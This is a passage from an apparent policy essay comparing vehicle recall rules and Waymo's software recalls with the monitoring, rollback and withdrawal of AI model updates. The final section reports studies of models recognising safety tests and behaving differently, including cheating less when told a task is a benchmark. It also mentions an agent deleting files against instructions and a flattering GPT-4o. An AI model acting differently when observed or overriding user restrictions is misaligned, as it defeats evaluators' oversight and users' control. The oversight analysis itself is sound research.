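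The new build has three times the event rate of the old one, a difference far too large to be chance. The monthly total doesn't show this, and the rate for the whole service looks like an improvement.

### How much use it takes to detect a change

Detecting a change in how often a rare event occurs takes a lot of data. Suppose an event occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000 with the old version, and the company wants to know whether an update has doubled that rate. It gives each version to a random group of users and counts the events. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling (the test's "power") and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed.

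For rare events, the number of conversations needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to a one-sided 5% test, while 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. With the rates above:

n = 6.18 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 185,000 conversations per version

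On average, the old version would produce about 19 events in that many conversations and the new one about 37. Detecting a doubling in the rate of any rare event takes roughly these numbers of events, so if the event is ten times rarer, the company needs ten times as many conversations.

The same formula applies to miles driven. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 crashes per million miles, a manufacturer needs about 18.5 million miles with each version. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drove 150 miles a day would take about four months to cover that distance. A manufacturer that released an update every month would replace each version long before it had enough crash data to judge that version.

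A popular AI model has an advantage here, because 1% of 10 million daily conversations adds up to 185,000 in less than two days. A company that already knows the old version's rate precisely needs only about 80,000 conversations with the new version, but comparing them with past data can be misleading if users have started asking different questions.

In practice the company may need more conversations than the formula gives. The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but one user may have the same problem 50 times. Testing for many kinds of event also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which is 64% for 20 independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate. If the company lowers the rate to 0.25% per test to compensate, it needs about 400,000 conversations per version instead of 185,000.

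### When false alarms outnumber real events

The calculation also assumes that the company can recognise every event. A crash usually leaves a damaged car, but nobody can read 10 million conversations a day to find problems, so companies use programs called classifiers to flag the conversations likely to contain one.

Suppose a classifier finds every real event and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations. In 185,000 conversations with the old version, it flags about 19 real events and 185 harmless conversations, so only about 9% of the flags are correct. If the update doubles the real rate, the number of flags rises by only about 9%, from about 204 to 222. To detect such a small rise from the flags alone, the company would need about 1.4 million conversations per version. If the classifier also missed a fifth of the real events, the company would need about 2.2 million.

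More data does not help if the update also changes the false-alarm rate. A new version might use more medical terms and raise that rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, which would add as many flags as a true doubling of the events. A fall in false alarms could also hide a real increase in events.

People therefore have to check the flags. For an event that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, reviewers would have about 430 flagged conversations to read across both versions, which is manageable. For rarer events, the work grows quickly:

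| Old rate | Conversations needed | Real events | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 185,000 | 19 | 185 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.85 million | 19 | 1,850 |
| 1 in a million | 18.5 million | 19 | 18,500 |

These figures are for the old version alone. At five minutes each, 18,500 false alarms would take more than 1,500 hours to review. A second, more careful classifier could reduce the number of false alarms, but it would miss some real events. A regulator that compares companies also needs to know how each one's classifier performs, or the company with the least sensitive classifier will appear to have the safest model.

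### Staged release as a form of monitoring

A company can get the comparison these tests need if it first releases an update to a small share of users. Both versions then run at the same time, so a news event or the start of the school year affects both groups. The company should assign users at random, because volunteers for early access may use the model differently from other users.

With 10 million conversations a day, the first stage of the monthly update plan described earlier covers 200,000 conversations, just enough to detect a doubling in a harm that normally occurs once in 10,000. The second stage covers 5 million, enough to detect a doubling from about 4 in a million. To detect a doubling in a harm that normally occurs once in 10 million conversations, the company would need 185 million conversations per version. Even with half of all users on each version, that would take 37 days,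 and the next monthly update would be due before then.

By the time the comparison can reliably show a doubling, the new version has also produced about 37 events, roughly half of them because of the update. This may be acceptable for badly formatted answers, but a company cannot wait for 37 suicides before it acts. For severe harms, it has to investigate each case for a cause. Waymo's first software recall, for instance, followed just two collisions. Similarly, one log showing that an agent deleted a user's files after being told not to is enough reason to start looking for a fault.

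Companies therefore need records good enough to explain a single case as well as to count thousands. They could start with the earliest stage of a release, when there are few users and engineers can examine a larger share of serious complaints.

### Privacy

Conversations are more sensitive than most crash data. NHTSA can remove the exact date and part of the vehicle number from a crash report and still describe the accident. The details of a conversation about someone's depression may identify that person, but a reader may need those details to understand what the model did wrong.

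The company could keep a record of each answer that includes the time, the build identifier, the tools the model used and whether a filter intervened, but not the text. A classifier could add the type of event to the record before the company deleted the conversation. Regulators would receive totals for each build and would see the text only in serious cases, with names removed or with the user's consent.

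After the developer deletes the text, reviewers can no longer check whether the classifier was right. The developer could keep flagged conversations longer than others, along with a small random sample of the rest to estimate how many events the classifier misses. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores no conversations. Those customers would have to do the monitoring themselves and pass on the totals.

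### Harms that leave no log

A developer may have a complete log of a conversation and still not know that it caused harm. Someone who follows bad medical advice may become ill weeks later and never mention it to the chatbot. A programmer may install faulty code written by a model, which attackers exploit the following year. When an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, an applicant it ranks unfairly isn't the user and never sees the output.

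Carmakers have a milder version of this problem. According to NHTSA, manufacturers of privately owned cars with driver assistance may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. But crashes usually leave other traces, and NHTSA checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

AI regulators would need similar outside sources. The EU code suggests that developers review police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and help users and downstream companies report problems. SB 53 lets the public report critical safety incidents directly to the state, though few people are likely to see one that meets its thresholds. Doctors and poison centres could more easily notice everyday harms if their forms asked whether the patient had followed advice from an AI model, and which one. Patients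 could seldom name the build, but the company could look it up from the date and the user account.

### Open-weight models run by others

When other companies host an open-weight model, its developer does not have the logs or a count of conversations. Because the hosts have both, a reporting duty would have to apply to them as well. Otherwise, the developer could report only what it learned from the news or from users.

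A host's report should identify the original model, the hash of the weights the host used, and any changes such as compression, fine-tuning or a new system prompt. The model's name is not enough because a host's version can differ from the developer's, as Gao and colleagues' tests of Llama models showed, so a harmful answer might not be the developer's fault. If several hosts reported the same behaviour with the same hash, the weights would be a more likely cause, and the developer could warn everyone else who used them.

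Any such system would not cover people who run a model on a private computer. Requiring the software to report on its use would invade people's privacy, and malicious users could remove that function. For these copies, regulators would have to rely on tests before the model's release and on reports from victims and the police.

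## Recalls, rollbacks and forced withdrawals

When monitoring shows that a product is dangerous, the company has to repair it or take it out of use. In the United States, a carmaker that repairs a safety defect must also report it to the government, even if the repair is a short wireless update. An AI company can usually make the same kind of repair without telling anyone.

### How an American recall works

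A recall starts with a decision that a vehicle fails to meet a safety standard or otherwise poses an unreasonable safety risk. The manufacturer usually makes this decision, often after complaints or questions from NHTSA. The agency can also investigate and order a recall.

The manufacturer then has five working days to file a report. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, decided on 8 June 2026 to recall its cars because they could drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. It notified NHTSA on 12 June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the defect and the risk, gives the number of vehicles, and lists the events that led to the decision. NHTSA publishes these reports.

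Next, the manufacturer notifies owners by letter and fixes the defect for free. In its reply to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA asks for a copy of every notice within five days after it is sent. NHTSA also requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, so reporting on one recall can last about five years. In an ordinary recall, the progress reports show how many owners have brought their cars in.

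A manufacturer can file a recall report before it has a final remedy. In May, Waymo reported that its cars might not stop for flooded roads. It had only an interim fix, so NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing the final one. In June, Waymo filed a report about freeway construction zones, again without a final remedy, and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. It promised additional operating procedures and software that would help the cars avoid the zones and detect when they had entered one. On 2 July, it amended the report with more detail about the software: it recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car if it may already be in one.

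If NHTSA doubts that a remedy works, it can open a recall query. It asks the manufacturer for data and explanations, and it may then demand a new or wider recall.

### Why an over-the-air fix can be a recall

In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a manufacturer is conducting a recall when it updates its software to fix a safety problem, but not when it improves a system that is already reasonably safe. The word "recall" suggests cars going back to a workshop, and some people have argued that a wireless update shouldn't count. Smith replies that the legal duty depends on the safety problem, and an easy fix doesn't make the problem less serious.

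Smith prefers to distinguish "physical" from "virtual" recalls. A virtual recall rarely inconveniences the owner, and almost every car gets the repair. Tesla, Ford, GM, Waymo and Cruise have all carried out virtual recalls.

The word "recall" still causes confusion. In June 2026, the Houston television station ABC13 reported that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 robotaxis off the road. It later corrected the story, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), because the cars were still carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

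Smith expects wireless updates to also leave manufacturers less time to decide how much to test a fix and whether to disable the faulty feature, limit it, or leave it on until the fix is ready. Waymo has done all three. It stopped freeway driving after the construction zone incidents, tightened its weather limits after the flooding problem, and kept its cars driving near school buses while engineers prepared a fix.

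AI companies have similar options. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI used a new system prompt to limit the problem until it could restore the old version.

### The school bus recall

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software update made it possible for its cars to stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars already had a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software could then treat a car stopped for a school bus as blocking it.

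UN R156 requires manufacturers to look for this kind of dependency between functions. In the United States, no authority had to agree with Waymo's assessment before the update went out.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the faulty software release, which most cars received in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, the first known case |
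| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo had therefore finished the repair 15 days before it decided to declare the defect. During the investigation, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. The gap was longer in an earlier case, in which Waymo cars could hit gates and chains. NHTSA recorded that all the cars had the fix by 26 December 2024, but the recall came in May 2025.

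The recall report identifies the software release that introduced the school bus fault, explains the cause and discloses 12 related traffic citations. It also states that no collisions occurred. Without the recall rules, the fix might have appeared only as one item in a routine software release.

However, nobody received a recall letter, because Waymo owned all the affected cars and had no other owners or dealers to notify. Passengers, parents and school districts had to learn about the defect from NHTSA's website or the news. A law that applied the American notice rule to hosted AI models would have the same gap, because the company that made the model usually controls every copy.

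### Whether the fix worked

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). More incidents followed, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining cases in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the update.

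NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The query covers 2,895 vehicles and the recall covered 3,067, so both figures used in news reports are correct.

This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. Suppose the cars illegally passed five school buses a week for eight weeks before the fix, and 1.5 a week for 32 school weeks afterwards. That gives 40 incidents before and 48 after, so 55% happened after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by 70%. Waymo was also adding cars, which would raise the later count.

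Outsiders would need the number of incidents and the number of encounters with school buses to work out the real rate. NHTSA's document marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, as happened in the first known case in September 2025.

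Some of the later incidents may also have had another cause. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) describes how a remote operator in Michigan, who helped cars in unclear situations, misidentified a school bus. Correcting the car's prediction software would not prevent that mistake. NHTSA therefore has to find out why the later incidents happened as well as count them.

### Construction zones and California's freeway ban

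The construction zone recall followed two groups of incidents. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it changed its operating procedures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

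Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. The company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but a few days later three cars entered lanes coned off for construction, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Another car then tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

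California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It imposed the ban by changing Waymo's permit, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

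Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned intersections with manual traffic control, where cars had failed to stay stopped when police used hand signals. Waymo had already corrected that problem with an update.

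Reports differ on the size of these recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats the June filing's figure of 3,871 vehicles. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the November documents list 4,488. The figure for the flooded-roads recall comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

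| Problem | Recall reported | Vehicles | Remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Installed on all cars |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Interim limits only |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | In development, with freeway driving restricted |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | In development, with freeway driving stopped |
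| Manual traffic control | November 2026 | 4,488 | Already installed |

The June remedy reached every car, but similar incidents occurred about three months later. Those incidents may have had a different cause, and the November recall also covers a newer generation of the system. Still, a 100% completion rate means only that the company installed the update on every car, not that the update solved the problem.

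The recall and the state ban also differ in who decides when a function can return. Waymo resumed freeway driving in June, when it considered the remedy ready. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction will stay until the company has corrected the problems, and Waymo needs the state's permission to return.

The ban also covers only one function, so Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on city streets, where the construction zone problem matters less. An AI regulator could similarly suspend an agent's access to email or payments and leave the rest of the service running. This would work only if the dangerous function were easy to separate, as a payment tool is, and not for a problem like a model's tendency to flatter, which a company can't simply be ordered to switch off.

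### What a recall would add to an AI company's fix

AI companies sometimes publish much of what a recall report contains. The table compares Waymo's school bus filing with what Anthropic disclosed about its routing fault in 2025.

| Part of the report | Waymo's school bus recall | Anthropic's routing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Driverless software from 20 August until the release of 5 November | Claude Sonnet 4, with the fault starting on 5 August |
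| Extent | 3,067 cars, all with the defect | 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| Cause | A new way of predicting what others would do | Requests sent to the wrong servers |
| Repair | Finished on 17 November | First deployed on 4 September |
| Who can reopen the case | NHTSA | Anthropic |

The largest difference, shown in the last row, is that Anthropic closed the incident itself, and no regulator could require it to show that the fault was gone. Its disclosure was also voluntary, and a company with a more embarrassing fault might publish less.

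Under a recall rule, the company would first have to decide formally whether the fault was a safety defect. It would also have to record, as Waymo did, when it learned of the fault and who made the decision. Such a record discourages delay because investigators can later compare the date of the first warning with the date of the filing. OpenAI's record would have shown that expert testers had found the flattering version of GPT-4o slightly off before the launch.

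A public record would also help people recognise repeated faults. Anyone who compares Waymo's June and November reports can see that its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes twice in one year. AI companies each describe their faults in their own way, in blog posts, changelogs and status pages, so a researcher counting repeated faults has to search for them and may find that a page has changed.

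Notices about a faulty AI model would have to go to downstream developers. NHTSA's form has a section for a similar group, manufacturers that bought the defective equipment to install in their own vehicles. A company that builds a medical assistant on another company's model needs to know about a fault in that model so it can warn its own users, who may never have heard of the original developer.

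These notices would also have to deal with past answers. When Waymo corrects its software after a car illegally passes a school bus, the incident is already over and the next journey uses the new version. But a faulty AI answer can remain in use for years after the model is repaired, for example as a line of code in a bank's software or a dose in a hospital's guidelines.

Suppose a software company used a model to write 40,000 short pieces of code while 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong server. About 320 pieces would be affected. If each answer carried a build identifier taken from the server that produced it, the developer could send the company a list of those 320. Without it, the company would have to recheck all 40,000 or accept the risk.

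The check on the repair should be specific. Suppose a fault has raised the error rate on questions about drug doses from 1% to 3%. The recall report could commit the company to reducing the rate to 1.2% or less on 10,000 new questions within a week. With that many questions, a model with a true error rate of 1% would rarely score above 1.2% by chance. The company would then repeat the test after 90 days and after each update in between, because a later change could bring the fault back. Waymo's cars were again entering closed freeway lanes about three months after the June repair.

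This procedure takes time, and using it for every error would be excessive. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers made it slightly worse at programming, but there is little reason to handle that with a safety recall. A short public note would be enough. The procedure needs a definition that separates such errors from dangerous ones.

### What counts as a defect

The American definition works partly because vehicle standards are detailed. If a standard sets a minimum brightness for headlamps, anyone with the right instrument can show that a headlamp falls short. The broader test, an unreasonable risk to safety, leads to more disputes. Smith notes that people often disagree about which risks are unreasonable and expects software to make these disputes more frequent.

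In the school bus case, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on a recall. This comparison is relevant because taking robotaxis off the road could put more people in cars with human drivers. But it doesn't settle the question, because a software fault may be present in all 3,067 cars and one update may remove it from all of them. A company that can easily correct a dangerous fault should do so even if its cars are safer on average than human drivers.

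The same reasoning applies to AI. A model may give better medical advice than its predecessor overall and still recommend a dangerous dose of one medicine for children. If the developer can correct that dose, the model's better overall performance is a poor reason to leave the error in place. But a single error cannot be enough to make a model defective, because every current model gives some wrong answers and all of them would then be under constant recall.

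One workable definition would treat a service as defective if its error rate on a safety test exceeded the limit the company declared in the model's assessment, or if a repeatable fault could cause death or serious injury. The first criterion is easy to check but depends on what the company chose to measure. The second could cover unmeasured faults, but regulators and companies would argue about it, as they do for cars.

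People also disagree about which behaviour is bad. Some users consider it a fault when a model refuses to discuss a subject, while others want it to refuse. Flattery raises the same problem, since an answer one person finds dishonest may seem kind to another. A recall rule would be more credible if it started with physical harm, security failures and actions a user had forbidden.

Companies also have an incentive to describe safety repairs as improvements. According to Wilson, Waymo has argued that existing recall procedures do not suit software that the company is continually improving. The argument has some merit, because a company that finds and reports many faults can seem worse than one that doesn't look for them, and the word "recall" alarms people who do not know that the cars are already repaired. A regulator could use a milder name for a virtual recall and simplify the letters, which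 Smith also considers outdated. But it should keep the report and the later check, because frequent updates also give a company more chances to introduce faults.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department took a different legal route, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models. They became available again 19 days later, on 1 July.

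Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The main law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's regulations can also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that offers a model to the public over the internet rarely knows each user's nationality. If it needs a licence for some users, it may have to close the service to everyone until it can identify them.

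The legal basis therefore differs from that of a recall. NHTSA has to identify a defect or a breach of a standard, but under export controls a model could be a concern because it works as intended and would be useful to a foreign military. Retraining it to make fewer mistakes would not help, but limiting who can use it or removing a particular ability might.

The procedures also differ. Before NHTSA orders a recall, it must give the manufacturer a chance to respond, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in court. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules on public notice and judicial review, and information from licence applications is generally confidential. That secrecy is sometimes justified, because a public description of how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers.

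For customers, though, the conditions for return matter as much as the reason for withdrawal. A hospital can't tell from a model's return alone whether the developer changed it, accepted restrictions on its users, or persuaded the department to drop the objection. The hospital should repeat its own tests if the developer changed the model, but it can carry on as before if only the list of permitted users changed.

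A law on emergency withdrawals could resolve these questions and still let the government act as quickly as it can under export controls. The government would give the developer its reasons in writing, name the affected builds and set a date on which the order would lapse unless a court or another body extended it. It would also state what the developer had to do to restore the service. An independent reviewer could see the confidential evidence, and customers would receive a short notice of whether the restored model had a new build identifier.

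Under a licensing law, companies would know in advance which models needed permission and what tests applied. A sudden withdrawal gives them no such rule to follow with the next update, even if the government's measures amount to licensing in practice, as Lawfare argues.

### People who rely on a withdrawn model

Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because GPT-5 did not suit the way they worked and others because they had become attached to GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

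OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, though on a service as large as ChatGPT that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Businesses could still use the model through the API at that point.

In both removals, OpenAI was replacing an old product and hadn't declared a safety defect, so neither was a recall. But they suggest how a sudden recall might affect users. A person who talks to the same model every evening may feel a loss when it disappears. A company that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model may find that the replacement formats answers differently or refuses some of its requests. A hospital that has tested only the old version might have to choose between using an untested model and using none.

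Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o may also have been most at risk from its excessive agreement. That makes it harder to decide whether to withdraw the model, because keeping it could prolong the harm and removing it abruptly could upset vulnerable users. It would be reasonable to give them notice, let them export their conversations, and tell them where to find human help.

American recalls allow for different levels of urgency. NHTSA's report form has separate entries for advising owners not to drive the car and for advising them to park it outside. Manufacturers use the second when a parked car could catch fire. Most recalls need neither warning, and owners can keep driving until the repair. AI companies could similarly tell customers to stop using a model for drug doses but let them keep using it to summarise letters. If a developer had to withdraw the model immediately, it could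 offer the last assessed version as a temporary replacement.

The notice period for withdrawing a model should depend on how dangerous the model is. OpenAI usually gives API customers three to six months' notice, which is sensible for an ageing model without serious faults but would be far too long for one that leaks patients' records.

### Open weights that nobody can call back

Waymo installed its school bus fix on all affected cars in 12 days because it owned them and could reach them over the network. A developer of a hosted model can often act faster. When a model's weights are public, its developer can delete the files from its own website and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

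A recall notice would still be worth sending. It could give the hash of the faulty weights, explain the problem and link to a corrected version. Hosting companies could search their servers for the hash and replace the model, much as a carmaker uses identification numbers to find affected cars. A regulator could require large hosts to do this by a deadline.

However, compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its files' hashes even if the fault remains, so a notice that listed only the original hash would miss the modified versions. Hosts would also need records of which model each version came from, and the developer would have to give them a test for the fault that they could run on any version.

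Some people would refuse the corrected version of a model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may prefer a version with a missing safeguard, whereas few drivers want defective brakes. A recall notice that identifies the faulty version would also help that person find it. The developer could tell hosts first and publish the details later, but with thousands of hosts, the details might leak before then.

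The assessment before release has to be stricter for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because a later recall would reach only some of the copies. A developer could first offer the model only on its own servers, where it can still correct faults for everyone, and publish the weights after several months without a serious problem. This would not detect every danger, particularly one that appears only after fine-tuning, but it would give the developer a chance to fix the faults that ordinary users find in the first week before it releases permanent copies.

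### Rollbacks that restore old faults

Under UN R156, a vehicle must be able to roll back to its previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. Before the update starts, the vehicle must also have enough power to finish it or recover from a failure, because a flat battery could otherwise leave new braking software only partly installed.

This rule applies to failed installations. Waymo's August 2025 software installed correctly and then made the cars pass school buses, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o also ran as intended. In such cases the company needs to be able to reverse a successful update, which UN R156 does not explicitly require. This is relatively easy for hosted models if the company has kept the old weights, prompts, filters and serving software.

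Rolling back an update may bring back old faults. Suppose version 41 of a model answers dangerous requests 30% of the time when a user adds a certain phrase. Version 42 reduces this to 1% but gives wrong drug doses. If the company returns to version 41, the doses will be correct, but the phrase will work again. It may now cause more trouble than before, because people have had time to share it online.

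The company could restore the old weights and keep version 42's improved filter. That might solve both problems, but nobody has assessed the combination. The new filter may wrongly block some of the old weights' answers, or miss a kind of answer that only the old weights produce. The company should give the combination a new build identifier and run its standard tests on it before releasing it to everyone.

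Waymo chose to write a fix instead of returning to the software it had used before August. The fix took 18 days from the decision to the last installation, and the company recorded related citations until 14 November. Reverting might have been faster, but it would have removed the new prediction method and any improvements that depended on it. Whether reverting would have been safer depends on what those improvements prevented.

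AI developers can prepare for this choice before each release by retesting the previous version with the current filters and tools, including against attacks discovered since its original assessment. If it passes, they can restore it within hours. If it fails, they know before an emergency that a rollback would be dangerous, and they can prepare a more limited service, such as one without tools or medical advice.

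## Differences between vehicles and general-purpose models

A developer can test a new model before releasing it, or an old one before restoring it. To interpret the results, the developer has to know what the model is for, how good it has to be, and whether it will behave in use as it did in testing. Carmakers have reasonable answers to these questions, but AI developers often don't, which affects every mechanism in the vehicle rules to some degree.

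### One task under stated conditions

An automated driving system has a single task, and its manufacturer states the conditions in which the system can perform that task, known as the operational design domain. Under the draft global rules that Sidley describes, the manufacturer must specify geographic limits, types of road, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the traffic and other road users the system can handle.

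A defined operating domain makes many vehicle updates easy to classify. If an authority has approved a robotaxi for city streets in dry weather, an update for driving in snow goes beyond the domain, and the authority knows which tests are missing. An update that makes the car brake more smoothly at junctions stays within the domain, so the authority can repeat the old tests.

A general-purpose model has no such boundary, which is why the EU AI Act's test for substantial modifications fits it poorly. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the part of the test about compliance with the Act also doesn't help determine when a model has become a new one. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare with the changed one.

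A developer could publish a list of permitted uses for a model but would have trouble enforcing it. A robotaxi can measure its position and stay within its permitted area, whereas a model often cannot determine whether a question about a lethal dose comes from a nurse or a novelist.

Developers can enforce some limits on a general-purpose model's domain. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that Anthropic offers under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. An evaluator could treat a change to the safeguards or to the group of permitted users as a change of domain, but Fable's domain would still include almost every other subject.

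A general-purpose model has no specific intended purpose, so a rule that requires a new assessment only when the purpose changes cannot work for it. Companies can still use version identifiers and update records, which work for a product with any number of uses. Re-assessment triggers and change control plans can also work if they are based on the setup that evaluators tested and the behaviours they measured, rather than on the model's purpose.

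### The competent human driver

UN R185 also gives authorities a standard: a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" within its operational design domain and must not create unreasonable risk, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, links the same standard in the parallel global rules to avoiding deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UN News reports that manufacturers must support their case with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads.

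The standard is less precise than it sounds, because many of the requirements are qualitative and people can disagree about what a competent driver would have done. But they are all judging the same activity. Researchers can count injuries per kilometre, and courts have long experience of deciding whether a driver was careful.

General-purpose models write code, advise patients and run agents, so a regulator would need a different human comparison for each kind of work and a way to combine the results. Suppose a service handles 9 million programming requests and 1 million medical questions a day. An update cuts serious programming errors from 4% to 3% but raises serious medical errors from 1% to 1.5%. The total number of serious errors falls from 370,000 to 285,000 a day, but patients receive 5,000 more bad answers. A car update can also help some people and harm others, but the authority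 can compare the injuries the update prevents with those it causes.

For some uses, it isn't clear which human to compare the model with. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at three in the morning might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or gone back to sleep. The chatbot may be dangerous compared with a doctor but may save lives compared with going back to sleep. And no single person does the work of an agent that makes thousands of changes to a company's software overnight.

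This rules out a single pass mark for the whole model. It matters less for the rules on updates, because a regulator can require a new version to do no worse than the assessed one on each important test, without comparing either to a human. But this approach would allow flaws in the first version to persist. If the original model gave bad advice to 5% of patients, an update that also gave bad advice to 5% would pass.

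### Models that recognise tests

Vehicle regulators have some experience with products that behave differently in tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The EU now also tests emissions on public roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

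*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how models' awareness of being tested affects oversight. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the Singapore-based laboratory Neo Research found similar awareness in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

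A model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, so Anthropic tried to measure whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal calculations reviewed transcripts of its behavioural audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and this had influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

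These figures appear in a post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Its main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimated how far awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how much to adjust the audit results.

Other experiments suggest that the effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, then added one sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

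OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly had the largest gaps.

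An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The problem is especially serious for re-tests, because awareness can change between versions. In the following invented example, neither version suspects a test in real use. Both ignore a user's restrictions in 10% of tasks when they don't suspect a test and in 2% when they do.

| | Old version | New version |
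|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test, during testing | 30% | 80% |
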